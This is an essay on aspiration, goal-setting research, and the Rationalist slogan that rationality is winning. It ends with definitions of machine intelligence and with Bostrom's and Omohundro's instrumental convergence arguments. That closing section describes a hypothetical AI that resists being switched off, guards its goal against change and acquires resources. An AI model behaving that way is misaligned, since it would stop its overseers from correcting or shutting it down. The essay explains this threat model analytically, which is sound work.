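Callard's best-known example is a pair of students in a music appreciation class. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) calls them Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to like music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse a shortcut that left her as indifferent to music as before. She can't say exactly what she hopes to get from the class, and she sometimes has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

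Jane's present preferences don't seem to justify this effort. She finds symphonies a chore, and the shortcut would get her the grade. The preferences she hopes to have by the end would justify it, but she doesn't have them yet and may never. If her future approval were enough, it would also justify a class in anything else she could learn to love.

Her expected enjoyment of the result doesn't explain her choice either. Suppose she loses 5 units of value by taking the class and has a 40 per cent chance of gaining a love of music that she would later value at 30. The class is then worth 0.4 × 30 − 5 = 7. A drug that involves the same loss but has a 90 per cent chance of making her love sorting gravel just as much is worth 22, and she would surely turn it down. A Rationalist can reply that she also wants the things she loves to be worth loving. That is probably true, but she then needs some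 idea of what is worth loving, and she is taking the class partly to get one.

Callard answers that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she can't yet see clearly. It combines something that appeals to her now, such as the grade, with something that would move the person she is trying to become. Jane can't truthfully say that she listens because music is valuable in itself, since she doesn't yet love it that way, and saying that she listens for the grade would describe Brad rather than her. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard adds that someone like Jane knows her appreciation is defective and feels she needs to improve it.

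Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. He kept at it until running felt almost effortless, and came to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his own fatigue. His reasons for running changed along the way, but they were ordinary at every stage. Callard could say that Katsafanas began with self-cultivation, since he already valued fresh air and a clear head. But he also points out that Jane already has ordinary reasons, since she can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it.

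In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) thinks Callard makes her student too ignorant. If the student respects music but takes no pleasure in it, it is a mystery why she signed up. Wolfson thinks people in her position usually have some acquaintance with what they are taking up and want more of it. He compares them to the lover in Plato's *Symposium*, who is between ignorance and wisdom. He also quotes Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, who wrote that one really learns that skiing is enjoyable only by trying it and coming to enjoy it.

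Katsafanas and Wolfson seem right that Jane can enrol for ordinary reasons. The goal-based account can explain this too. She has seen enough to think that music is probably worth loving, and finding out is worth a term of listening. But the account is less good at explaining what happens during the term. In September, Jane might count sitting through a whole symphony as progress. By June she may think that was a poor test, because she now cares whether the orchestra plays well. Someone who judged her success only by her September goal would miss most of what she had learned.

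### Trying too hard

Jane can at least try to love music. Some other changes are harder to make by trying. Elster, in *States that are Essentially by-products*, describes states that people can reach only while aiming at something else. The version in his book *Sour Grapes* gives spontaneity as an example. A man who decides to be spontaneous at a party will keep checking whether he is succeeding, which a spontaneous person doesn't do. The same is true of being natural. Trying to fall asleep isn't contradictory in this way, but most people who lie awake trying only make it harder. Elster calls attempts to reach such states directly "excess of will".

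This rules out only some kinds of self-improvement. Anyone can aim directly at a larger vocabulary or at getting up at seven, because thinking about these things doesn't prevent them. Modesty and losing yourself in your work are much harder to aim at.

The obvious reply is that such states can be pursued indirectly. An insomniac can give up coffee, get up at the same time every day and read something dull in bed. Some therapists tell patients to try to stay awake in bed. An actor can rehearse until he no longer thinks about his hands. A Rationalist who judges methods by their results can recommend all of this, and that fully answers the case of sleep. It also answers the case of the actor who wants to be natural, as long as he stops monitoring himself on stage. Like the woman who plays board games to win for the sake of an absorbing evening, he can't choose each action by the goal he ultimately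 cares about.

Indirect pursuit is more awkward when it works by giving someone a new end. Suppose a lonely man reads that people with close friends are happier, and sets out to make a friend. He won't get much happiness from the friendship if he keeps treating it as a source of happiness, so his plan will work only if he comes to care about his friend for the friend's own sake. Ten years later the friend is dying, and visiting him every day makes the man miserable. The man should stop going if we judge him by his original goal, but keep going if we judge him by the end he has since acquired. A Rationalist would presumably judge him by the ends he has now and tell him to go. That is a good answer, but the Rationalist is then no longer judging the friendship by the goal for which the man began it.

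### Keeping a higher goal fixed

One way to keep the assumption of a settled end is to describe the end so generally that it survives the change. Jane might say both before and after the class that she wants to become wiser. L. A. Paul similarly suggests that people could choose parenthood to discover what it is like and who they will become. Callard objects that this would be an equally good reason to emigrate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this reason shows no concern for the child.

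"Become wiser" is a better goal than "discover something", because it at least rules out joining a sect that forbids questions. But it doesn't determine whether Jane should study music or philosophy, and her idea of wisdom may change along with her taste. She will have to work out what wisdom means as she goes, like the man who wants to be a good father. So she may have had an end before she started, but much of its content wasn't settled.

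Some effective altruists think people should choose a goal and then protect it. On this view, most people have only plans, such as a successful career, which they drop when those plans stop meeting their needs. A few adopt a life goal, which they want for its own sake and pursue in everything they do. Having such a goal includes taking care not to lose it, and someone who replaces it has failed by the old goal's standards.

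Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian in the nineteenth century fits this description. The Russian is a socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he may lose his ideals before he inherits, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

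The goal-based account explains the young socialist's precautions well, since someone who judges everything by his present ends will see losing them as a loss. Most readers will probably admire him too. But another young landowner might despise the peasants, worry that living among them would soften him, and make his wife promise to ignore any sympathy he comes to feel. His precautions protect his goal just as effectively, but we think worse of them because he would be learning something if he changed his mind, whereas wealth would have corrupted the socialist. A theory that takes people's ends as given can't account for this difference.

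Defenders of life goals can answer that a goal may be indirect, such as the goal of acting on whatever you would conclude after long and careful reflection. The second landowner would then have to allow that he might be wrong about the peasants. This is the most promising way to combine a fixed goal with changing values. But a person who reflected for years might still find several ways of life equally acceptable. And if Burnyeat is right about skiing, the landowner may have to live among the peasants before he can learn what he needs to know.

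## What happens when people improve themselves by pursuing goals

Most people who try to improve themselves have plainer aims than learning to love symphonies, such as earning more, exercising or finishing a thesis. Many Rationalists hoped that training in rationality would help with aims like these. Psychologists have separately tested whether setting explicit goals helps, which it could do even if rationality training doesn't.

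### Learning to be strategic

Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, asked why people pursue their own goals so badly. She was replying to a post about a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon argued that most ways of pursuing a goal are wrong, just as a child who has never studied calculus fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong. She saw no need to suppose that the man secretly fears success. People train for years to get a well-paid job without spending a few hours comparing salaries, or type all day with two fingers and never try a typing course.

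Salamon listed eight things that people don't do automatically. They include asking what you are trying to achieve, checking that the goal is really yours, deciding how you would recognise success, finding out how others succeeded, and testing unfamiliar methods while tracking which work. Without these habits, she wrote, people mostly act on impulse or choose something that feels associated with their goal, as cartoons feel associated with comedy.

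Salamon agrees with critics of the goal-based account that people don't normally act as it describes. She thinks that having goals in a fuller sense is part of what "rational" should mean, and that people can learn it. If so, showing that people rarely act this way doesn't count against her view, but showing that those who learned the skill did no better would. A May 2026 post, *Humans are not automatically strategic — "inner work" edition*, applies her idea to people working on their emotions, and compares them to someone who wants to learn Chinese and downloads Duolingo.

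In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), Patri Friedman answered that LessWrong's readers weren't practising any of this. He thought the hardest part of instrumental rationality is keeping your attention on what you have decided matters instead of on what is fun, and that a website full of short, entertaining posts trains people to do the opposite. He thought it might even leave them worse off than an ordinary distraction would, because they count the time as self-improvement and feel less need to do any real work. Friedman didn't object to people reading it for pleasure in the evening. For those who wanted to improve, he recommended groups that meet in person to practise particular skills, preferably with a paid coach, and that feel more like a gym than a bar.

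Friedman also thought that people need to re-examine their goals only about once a year and at major turning points, and that choosing tasks is fairly easy after that. This suits a man who needs to stop browsing and do his accounts better than it suits the painter, who changed her mind about what she wanted after a month of painting.

### The workshop study

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Salamon helped found, offered something closer to what Friedman wanted. At its workshops, people spent four days practising techniques together. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared what participants reported about a week before a workshop with what they reported roughly a year later. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people completed the first survey, and 135 of them completed the second. Their average age was 27.

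Keys reported the changes as effect sizes (*d*), which measure differences in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to above 62 per cent of it.

| Measure | Change (d) |
|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 |
| Finding emotions a help, not a hindrance | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
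| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.17 |
| Income | 0.05 |
| Hours worked | −0.10 |

All of these changes except the last two were statistically significant. Participants were happier with their work a year later, but they weren't earning more or working longer. A year may be too short for a change of habits to affect salary, and Keys doubted that longer hours would be an improvement.

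The study provides very little evidence about whether participants reasoned better. In one question, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Of the people who answered before the workshop, 34 per cent got it right, compared with 43 per cent of those who answered afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tests for three other errors couldn't show any improvement, because Keys couldn't detect those errors even in people who hadn't attended yet.

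The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. Keys decided against one because it would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. But Keys warned that a trial with few participants and many measures is likely to produce some false positives.

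Keys looked for other explanations of the later results. If participants had just been maturing, those who answered the second survey after 15 months should have improved more than those who answered after six, but they hadn't. Conscientiousness does rise in people's twenties, but only by about 0.03 a year. This is fairly good evidence against steady maturing, but weaker evidence against the possibility that people sign up when life is going badly and would have recovered within six months anyway. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. Their answers ranged from −4 to 3 on a scale from −10 to 10, which suggests mainly that they didn't know.

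The 61 people who never answered the second survey may also have gained less. If they didn't change at all, the true effects are 69 per cent as large as the reported ones, and the gain in satisfaction with work falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys thought this too pessimistic, because people who needed several reminders had improved almost as much as most of the others.

The largest gains are the hardest to trust. Among the questions about projects, the answers that changed most were about thinking in advance about obstacles, which the workshop tells people to do. Someone who has learned that planning for obstacles is a good idea may report doing it more often even if they don't. Keys recognised this problem and put less weight on those results. The share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent. Relationship status is harder to exaggerate, but some single people in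 their twenties would have found a partner that year anyway.

Even if the workshop caused the changes, its lessons in rationality may not have. Safigan, in *Experiential Learning Groups*, followed 30 adults for 14 weeks after a three-day seminar run by a different organisation. That study also had no control group, and it found improvements in life satisfaction and mood of 0.5 to 1.2, far larger than CFAR's. The shorter follow-up may explain much of the gap, but it seems that several intense days among new people can make participants feel better whatever the subject. Keys deliberately counted new friendships among the workshop's effects. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to go, but it makes Keys's study a poor test of whether *rationality* helps people win.

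People were still relying on this study ten years later. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* calls its results impressive compared with those of antidepressants, whose effect size is typically about 0.3. The comparison unfairly favors CFAR, because 0.3 is the drugs' improvement over a placebo, and patients who take a placebo often improve a good deal. CFAR's figures compare people only with themselves a year earlier, so they include any improvement a placebo would have produced.

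### Where the successful Rationalists are

Another test of the training is what Rationalists have achieved. The blogger Scott Alexander argued on LessWrong in 2009 that advanced training in rationality brings little practical success beyond what ordinary good sense provides. *No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?* (2018) reported that he still thought so. It also relayed one explanation, that training can improve people only a limited amount from where they start.

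In September 2020 the blog Applied Divinity Studies asked where all the winners were. The essay's first examples included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill and the heads of GiveWell, which recommends charities, but it discounts them because much of their success came from persuading other people that rationalism matters. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, *Where are all the successful rationalists?*, one reader compared this to someone getting rich only by selling courses on how to get rich. The essay's author admitted to reading Rationalist blogs for company and said the blogs had mostly been a distraction at work and had made conversation harder.

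Several readers replied that the essay leaves out what people were trying to win. Many Rationalists want to understand the world or write about it, so it is unsurprising that few run large companies. Others pointed out that most successful effective altruists were still between 25 and 35, and that members of the community had stocked up on food in February 2020, before the shops ran out. In the LessWrong thread on the essay, someone observed that if every Rationalist became twice as rich as they would otherwise have been, outsiders would hardly notice.

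The reply about different goals is good if people had those goals beforehand. If they choose them afterwards to match whatever they achieved, nobody can lose. The point about invisible gains is also right, but it means the community's record can neither support nor refute the slogan.

Neither side can settle this by listing names, because nobody knows how many successes to expect from a similar group of clever young people who had never read LessWrong. The visitor to the island of lottery players made the same mistake by looking only at the winner. One reader thought it about 60 per cent likely that over a quarter of "superforecasters" (the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) had some contact with the community. He ran a poll to check and reported that he had probably been wrong.

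Research on the general population gives the slogan some support. In 2007 the psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested 360 adults on skills such as judging how confident to be and not being swayed by how a question is worded. People who did well reported fewer misfortunes of the kind that bad decisions cause, such as missed flights and unpaid debts, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence. This is only a correlation, and it concerns avoiding failures more than achieving anything remarkable. It also doesn't show that a course can teach these skills.

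### Slow and noisy feedback

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, thinks "rationality is winning" is a poor guide for people who want to become more rational, even if it is true in some sense. In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, he argues that learning depends on feedback, and that success in life is slow feedback, heavily influenced by luck.

Suppose a course raises a woman's chance of having a good year from 50 to 55 per cent. Over ten years she can expect five and a half good years instead of five, a difference she would never notice. To detect it reliably after one year, a researcher would have to compare about 1,600 people who took the course with as many who didn't, and CFAR had only 135 participants. The commuter can correct her opinion of the bus within a few months because she gets a clear result every morning, but she couldn't learn to choose a career that way.

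Arnold also distrusts the slogan for other reasons. People often win by copying their neighbours and working hard, so a course that teaches whatever helps people win will turn into ordinary self-help. He thinks careful reasoning is most useful where information is scarce and common wisdom gives no guidance, as in starting a company or in the first weeks of a pandemic, though he adds that many Rationalists then stayed in strict lockdown too long. He also worries about people who ask whether it is rational to believe something false because it is useful. The first people in a group to try this may have the judgement to do it safely, but those who join later, attracted by the promise of winning, may not reason well enough to tell whether they are winning.

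One reader objected that he had taken up rationality for a purpose and would drop it if something else served that purpose better. Arnold replied that this might be fine. *Winning doesn't need to flow through increases in rationality* similarly suggests that an altruist called Alice might achieve more by looking after her health and friendships than by reading more about rationality. Its author later conceded that hardly anyone holds the view it attacks. Another reader, a trader, thought people should choose fields where feedback is quick and honest, such as poker or trading. That is sensible advice for practising, but it won't help much with marriage or a career.

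Sam Bankman-Fried's career shows how misleading success can be as feedback. In 2020, when he ran a cryptocurrency trading company, someone answering the complaint that Rationalists don't win named him as the community's biggest financial success. His exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Anyone who used results to decide whose thinking to imitate in 2020 might have picked him. When a reader asked in *Why is LW not about winning?* (July 2025) for more attention to gaining power and resources, Arnold cited Bankman-Fried in answering that groups which focus on winning soon start seeking power and reasoning badly. A single fraud can't establish that, since fraud is common among people who have never heard the slogan, but it does support his narrower point that the true result can take a long time to appear.

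Salamon came to a related conclusion in *Comment reply* (2022), which she describes as personal guesswork: CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped in developing an art of rationality. Its teachers kept a technique if they found it convincing and if students liked it and seemed changed by it. They seldom checked whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the classroom, because such checks are slow and unpredictable, and a teacher who skips them will have more impressive lessons to offer. She had expected the students' own goals to keep the teaching focused on what worked. But for most of those goals, people can feel they are making progress just by getting better at persuading others or themselves.

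One of Salamon's techniques was a structured conversation between what a person believes in theory and what they expect in their gut. She used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out doing work he thought important. He came away no longer worried, so the technique would have looked like a success that afternoon, but he returned to the work and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon now suspects that the technique often helped people talk themselves into what they already wanted to believe.

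Training does seem to work when the feedback is good. In a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence services, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political events, and the organisers scored every forecast once the outcome was known. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson of less than an hour on probability and common biases. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the others. This is stronger evidence than anything CFAR has, but it concerns epistemic rationality and doesn't show whether the better forecasters led more successful lives.

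### Specific and difficult goals

Psychologists have tested goal-setting much more thoroughly than anyone has tested rationality workshops. The best-known theory comes from Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who argue that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy one or an instruction to do their best. For this to work, people have to accept the goal, be able to reach it and get feedback on their progress.

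A 2017 review by Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage combined 384 tests that isolated the effect of setting a goal, with more than 16,000 participants. The average effect was 0.34, and it was larger for difficult goals and for goals that people set publicly. Locke and Latham's own 2002 summary reported effects of 0.42 to 0.80 for specific, difficult goals compared with being told to "do your best". Much of their evidence came from short tasks with a clear score, whereas the later review included attempts to change everyday behaviour, which may be why its figure is lower.

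In one of Latham's early studies, drivers for an American logging company were loading their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight. The company asked them to aim for 94 per cent and offered no extra pay. Within months they were loading about 90 per cent. Like CFAR's study, this one compared people with their earlier selves, but it measured the weight of the trucks, which didn't depend on the drivers' opinions of themselves.

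The driver is a good example of the goal-based account. He knows the goal before he starts, he can tell a better result from a worse one, and it makes no difference how he stacks the logs as long as the load is safe. Peli Grietzer's claim that rational people don't have goals is hard to reconcile with how much this goal helped, unless he means only final goals. Tenenbaum could easily accept the result, because on his view the driver is loading a truck and the company has told him more exactly what would count as doing it.

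These experiments compare people who have specific goals with people who have vaguer ones, such as doing their best to load a truck. The results support making an end more specific, but they can't show that all rational action starts from an end, because everyone in the experiments had one. It also matters that somebody else had usually worked out what was worth aiming at.

Goals help less as tasks become more complicated. In a 1987 review of 125 studies, Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke found an effect size of 0.76 for simple tasks such as brainstorming and 0.42 for complex ones such as scientific work. A goal can do harm while someone is still learning. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman gave trainees an air traffic control simulation and found that a performance goal interfered early on, when learning the rules took all their attention, but helped once they had learned them.

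Locke and Latham reasonably recommend a learning goal in such cases, like finding four ways to land planes faster. Jane could set a goal of noticing three new things in every symphony, and she would probably learn more than if she aimed to enjoy the music by June. She would have an explicit goal without knowing what she is supposed to get from the music, which is also how Callard describes her.

The newest review of goals in sport, which Ollie Williamson and colleagues published in 2022, covers 27 studies and bears more directly on winning. Athletes who aimed at an outcome, such as beating an opponent, hardly improved (an effect size of 0.09). Those who aimed at a personal standard, such as a faster time, improved more (0.44), and those who concentrated on part of their technique improved most (1.36). The last figure is suspiciously large and comes from few studies, so the true effect is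 probably smaller. Specific goals did no better than vague ones.

A tennis player who wants to win may therefore do better to think about her serve than about winning. A Rationalist can accept this, since thinking about her serve is a means to winning and the slogan has always been about methods that work. But this is awkward for anyone who takes the slogan as advice about what to think about on court.

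Vague goals may suit some people better. In a small experiment on walking, Rebecca Hawkins and colleagues found that people who already exercised went furthest in six minutes when they had a specific distance to reach, while people who rarely exercised went furthest when asked only to see how far they could go. One possible reason is that beginners don't know what distance to aim for. Another is that missing a target is discouraging, an explanation that doesn't depend on ends being indeterminate.

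### If-then plans

A person can have an excellent goal and never act on it, like the man who kept listening to the radio instead of baking. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed adding to the goal a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Someone who means to exercise more might decide that if it is Tuesday and she has finished lunch, she will go for a run.

Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer reviewed 642 tests of such plans in 2024. The average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were already strongly motivated. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests found an average effect of 0.65, near the top of the later range.

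In one early experiment, students agreed to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and to send it in within two days. About a third of them did so, compared with about 70 per cent of students who had also decided when and where they would write it. Effects in ordinary life tend to be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) worked with a company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations. About 33 per cent of those who received a reminder with the clinic's times got vaccinated, compared with about 37 per cent of those whose reminder also invited them to write down a date and time.

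The evidence is less encouraging for things people have to do repeatedly. In a study of 877 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked one group to choose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and a control group to record when they had exercised in the previous two. They found no effect on attendance. Writing down some times is a weaker plan than a rehearsed if-then rule, so this doesn't refute Gollwitzer. Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller also found that detailed plans helped people who had one goal but not people who had six, apparently because the plans reminded them how hard it would be to do everything.

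These results fit Tenenbaum's account of the man and his cake well, since it would help the man to decide in advance when to turn off the radio, such as the next time the news comes on. They fit the goal-based account equally well, because even someone whose ends were perfectly definite could forget or get distracted, and such plans would help with that. Dalton and Spiller's finding is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to run a whole life by explicit plans, since most people care about more than six things.

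CFAR teaches if-then plans. Part of its course therefore has good experimental support, whatever one makes of its own survey.

### When goals backfire

In their 2009 article *Goals Gone Wild*, Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman collected evidence of the damage that goals can do. One danger is that people stop noticing whatever the goal leaves out. In an earlier study, Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to correct a passage with errors in both grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both than those told to work on the grammar or on the content.

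Another danger is cheating. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) had students make words out of a set of letters and report their own scores. Students with a specific target exaggerated more often than students told to do their best, even when no money depended on it, and they were most likely to exaggerate when they had only just missed the target. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears set its car mechanics a target of $147 in sales an hour, and mechanics across the country charged customers for repairs they didn't need.

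Locke and Latham replied that their critics were relying too much on anecdotes, and that a company that sets a foolish goal should blame the goal it chose. This is partly fair. Sears wanted profits and loyal customers, and hourly sales were a bad measure of either, so the goal-based account can explain what went wrong. It can also explain what the students did, since they followed their instructions and attention is limited. But the reply holds only if someone could have written down a better goal. A manager can add "and don't cheat" to a target for car repairs, but it is much harder to write a target for good mathematics, as Terence Tao's list of 21 kinds suggests, or for bringing up a child.

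These experiments also don't show that the students came to care about the wrong thing, as happens in value capture. A student who exaggerates her score for ten minutes probably still values honesty afterward.

Happiness seems to be the goal that people are most likely to undermine by pursuing it. Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2003) played people Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, and those told to make themselves feel as happy as possible ended up in a worse mood than those who just listened. Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) had some women read a newspaper article about the importance of happiness, and others one about the importance of accurate judgement. All of them then watched a film clip. When the clip was cheerful, the women who had read about happiness enjoyed it less. They seem to have been disappointed that they weren't happier.

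Later studies have narrowed this finding. Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon (2013) repeated the musical experiment with a cheerful piece by Aaron Copland as well as the Stravinsky, and found that people who tried to feel happier succeeded with the Copland. The most recent large study, by Felicia Zerwas and colleagues (2024), drew on surveys of about 1,800 people. People who merely wanted very much to be happy were no worse off than anyone else, but those who kept worrying about whether they were happy enough had lower well-being, partly because they felt bad about their feelings even on good occasions.

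This partly supports Elster's view that some states come only as by-products of aiming at something else. The harm comes from worrying about happiness, and people can evidently want to be happy without worrying about it. Unhappy people may also worry more because they are unhappy, and a survey can't rule this out.

How people pursue happiness may matter more than how much they want it. Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2018) used a German survey that had asked people what they could do to become more satisfied with their lives, or to stay satisfied. A year later, people whose ideas involved others, such as seeing more of their friends and family, had become more satisfied, partly because they were spending more time with them. People who had planned to find a better job or give up smoking had not. People came up with their own ideas, so the sociable group may have differed in other ways. A Rationalist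 would probably say that the sociable group had found a better means to happiness. MacIntyre could answer that they had found part of what a good life consists of, and the survey results are consistent with both views.

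## How winning became a theory of optimising agents

The logging drivers worked towards a target that somebody else had set, and many people who write about future AI imagine it in much the same position. Yudkowsky was working on AI before he became known for writing about human reasoning, and he described rational people and powerful intelligences in similar words. He defined a rational person as one who chooses actions that lead to outcomes higher in her preferences. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Optimization* that a powerful intelligence steers the world into regions higher in its preferences.

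The goal-based account of human action rests on four assumptions. Theories of artificial agents rely on three of them at different steps: that the end comes first, that it is an outcome separate from the way of reaching it, and that the agent can rank outcomes. They rely less on the fourth, that we should judge choices one at a time.

### Measuring how small a target was

Yudkowsky wanted to measure how good a process is at steering. To do this, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by the preferences of the process, and count how many are at least as good as the one it reached:

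optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means the target was half the size. Suppose an engineer wants a machine to run as fast as possible, and its control panel has ten on-off switches, which gives 1,024 possible settings. If she finds the best setting, she has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If she finds the eighth best, eight settings are at least as good as hers, so she has hit a target of 1 in 128, or 7 bits. Twenty bits is about one in a million. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no other arrangement of its atoms would drive at all, so its designers hit a tiny target even though better cars are possible.

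The measure requires a complete ranking, so it doesn't apply to the woman who can't rank the egg against the album. Yudkowsky also doesn't count a process with circular preferences as optimising while it cycles through them.

The measure also ignores how the engineer found the setting. She scores 10 bits whether she flipped the switches at random and got lucky or spent a week trying all 1,024 settings. To allow for luck, Yudkowsky suggested in *Measuring Optimization Power* that plans be judged by their expected utility as well as by their results. He also defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation in many domains, so a fair score takes account of the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid compared with human engineers, because it took billions of years and a whole planet to produce its designs. A reader asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which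 also let people achieve unlikely things. Another reader answered that rich people are buying the results of other people's intelligence, which is true of someone who buys a phone but less obviously true of someone who inherits a gold mine.

### A formula for intelligence

A year earlier, two AI researchers had published a more ambitious definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed what psychologists had said about human intelligence and noticed how often success came up. Robert Sternberg, for instance, had defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

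Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. It could be a game in which the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
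- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. With two fair coins, the best agent always guesses one head, which is right half the time.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

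Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/8, and a complex one that takes 10 bits and has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 0.9 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0009. A crude learner that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625, about 70 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter ranked a very basic learning program above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

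Legg and Hutter separated intelligence from success on a single occasion. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person would be saying yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck", and say that what matters is choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what you know.

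Legg and Hutter's definition relies on Occam's razor to determine which actions win. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "add two", but they also fit a complicated formula whose next value is 58. The definition gives simple environments more weight, so it favours agents that expect 10. This supports Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument that nobody can learn from winning alone which principles of reasoning to trust, because the definition measures winning only after someone has chosen to include Occam's razor.

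The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design, which considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can work out K for every environment. It serves as an ideal, as expected utility did for Yudkowsky.

In this framework, the end is fixed before the agent acts. The agent receives rewards from its environment, and its only goal is to collect them. Legg and Hutter regard this as flexible, since an environment can reward anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle. But the framework cannot accommodate the painter who came to prefer colour to likeness, unless somebody had decided beforehand how much reward colour was worth. The formula does, however, score the whole rule by which the agent acts rather than each choice separately.

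### Why almost any goal might lead to the same behaviour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar idea of intelligence to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of this skill could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine could be a brilliant planner and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

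Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be excellent at acting on it, for example by arranging to have all his operations on Tuesdays.

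The thesis fits with Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire, since no amount of learning would then give the sand-counter a new goal. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people, because a clever machine might never acquire those beliefs, or might have a desire strong enough to override them. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

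This step depends on the assumption that an agent has its end before it starts to reason. That is easier to accept for a machine built to count sand than for someone like Jane, the student in the music class, who found out what she wanted from music partly by getting better at judging it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that we can predict some of a machine's behaviour even if its goal could be almost anything. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he reasoned from microeconomics that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises these tendencies as trying to become more efficient, keep the goal from being changed, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful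 for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because people can have a practical reason to do something, such as filing a tax return to stay out of trouble, without having a drive to do it.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it will calculate more digits if it is still running next year. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal to counting sand, because it would then calculate fewer. It has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate faster. The machine would have these reasons even if it didn't fear death or dislike people.

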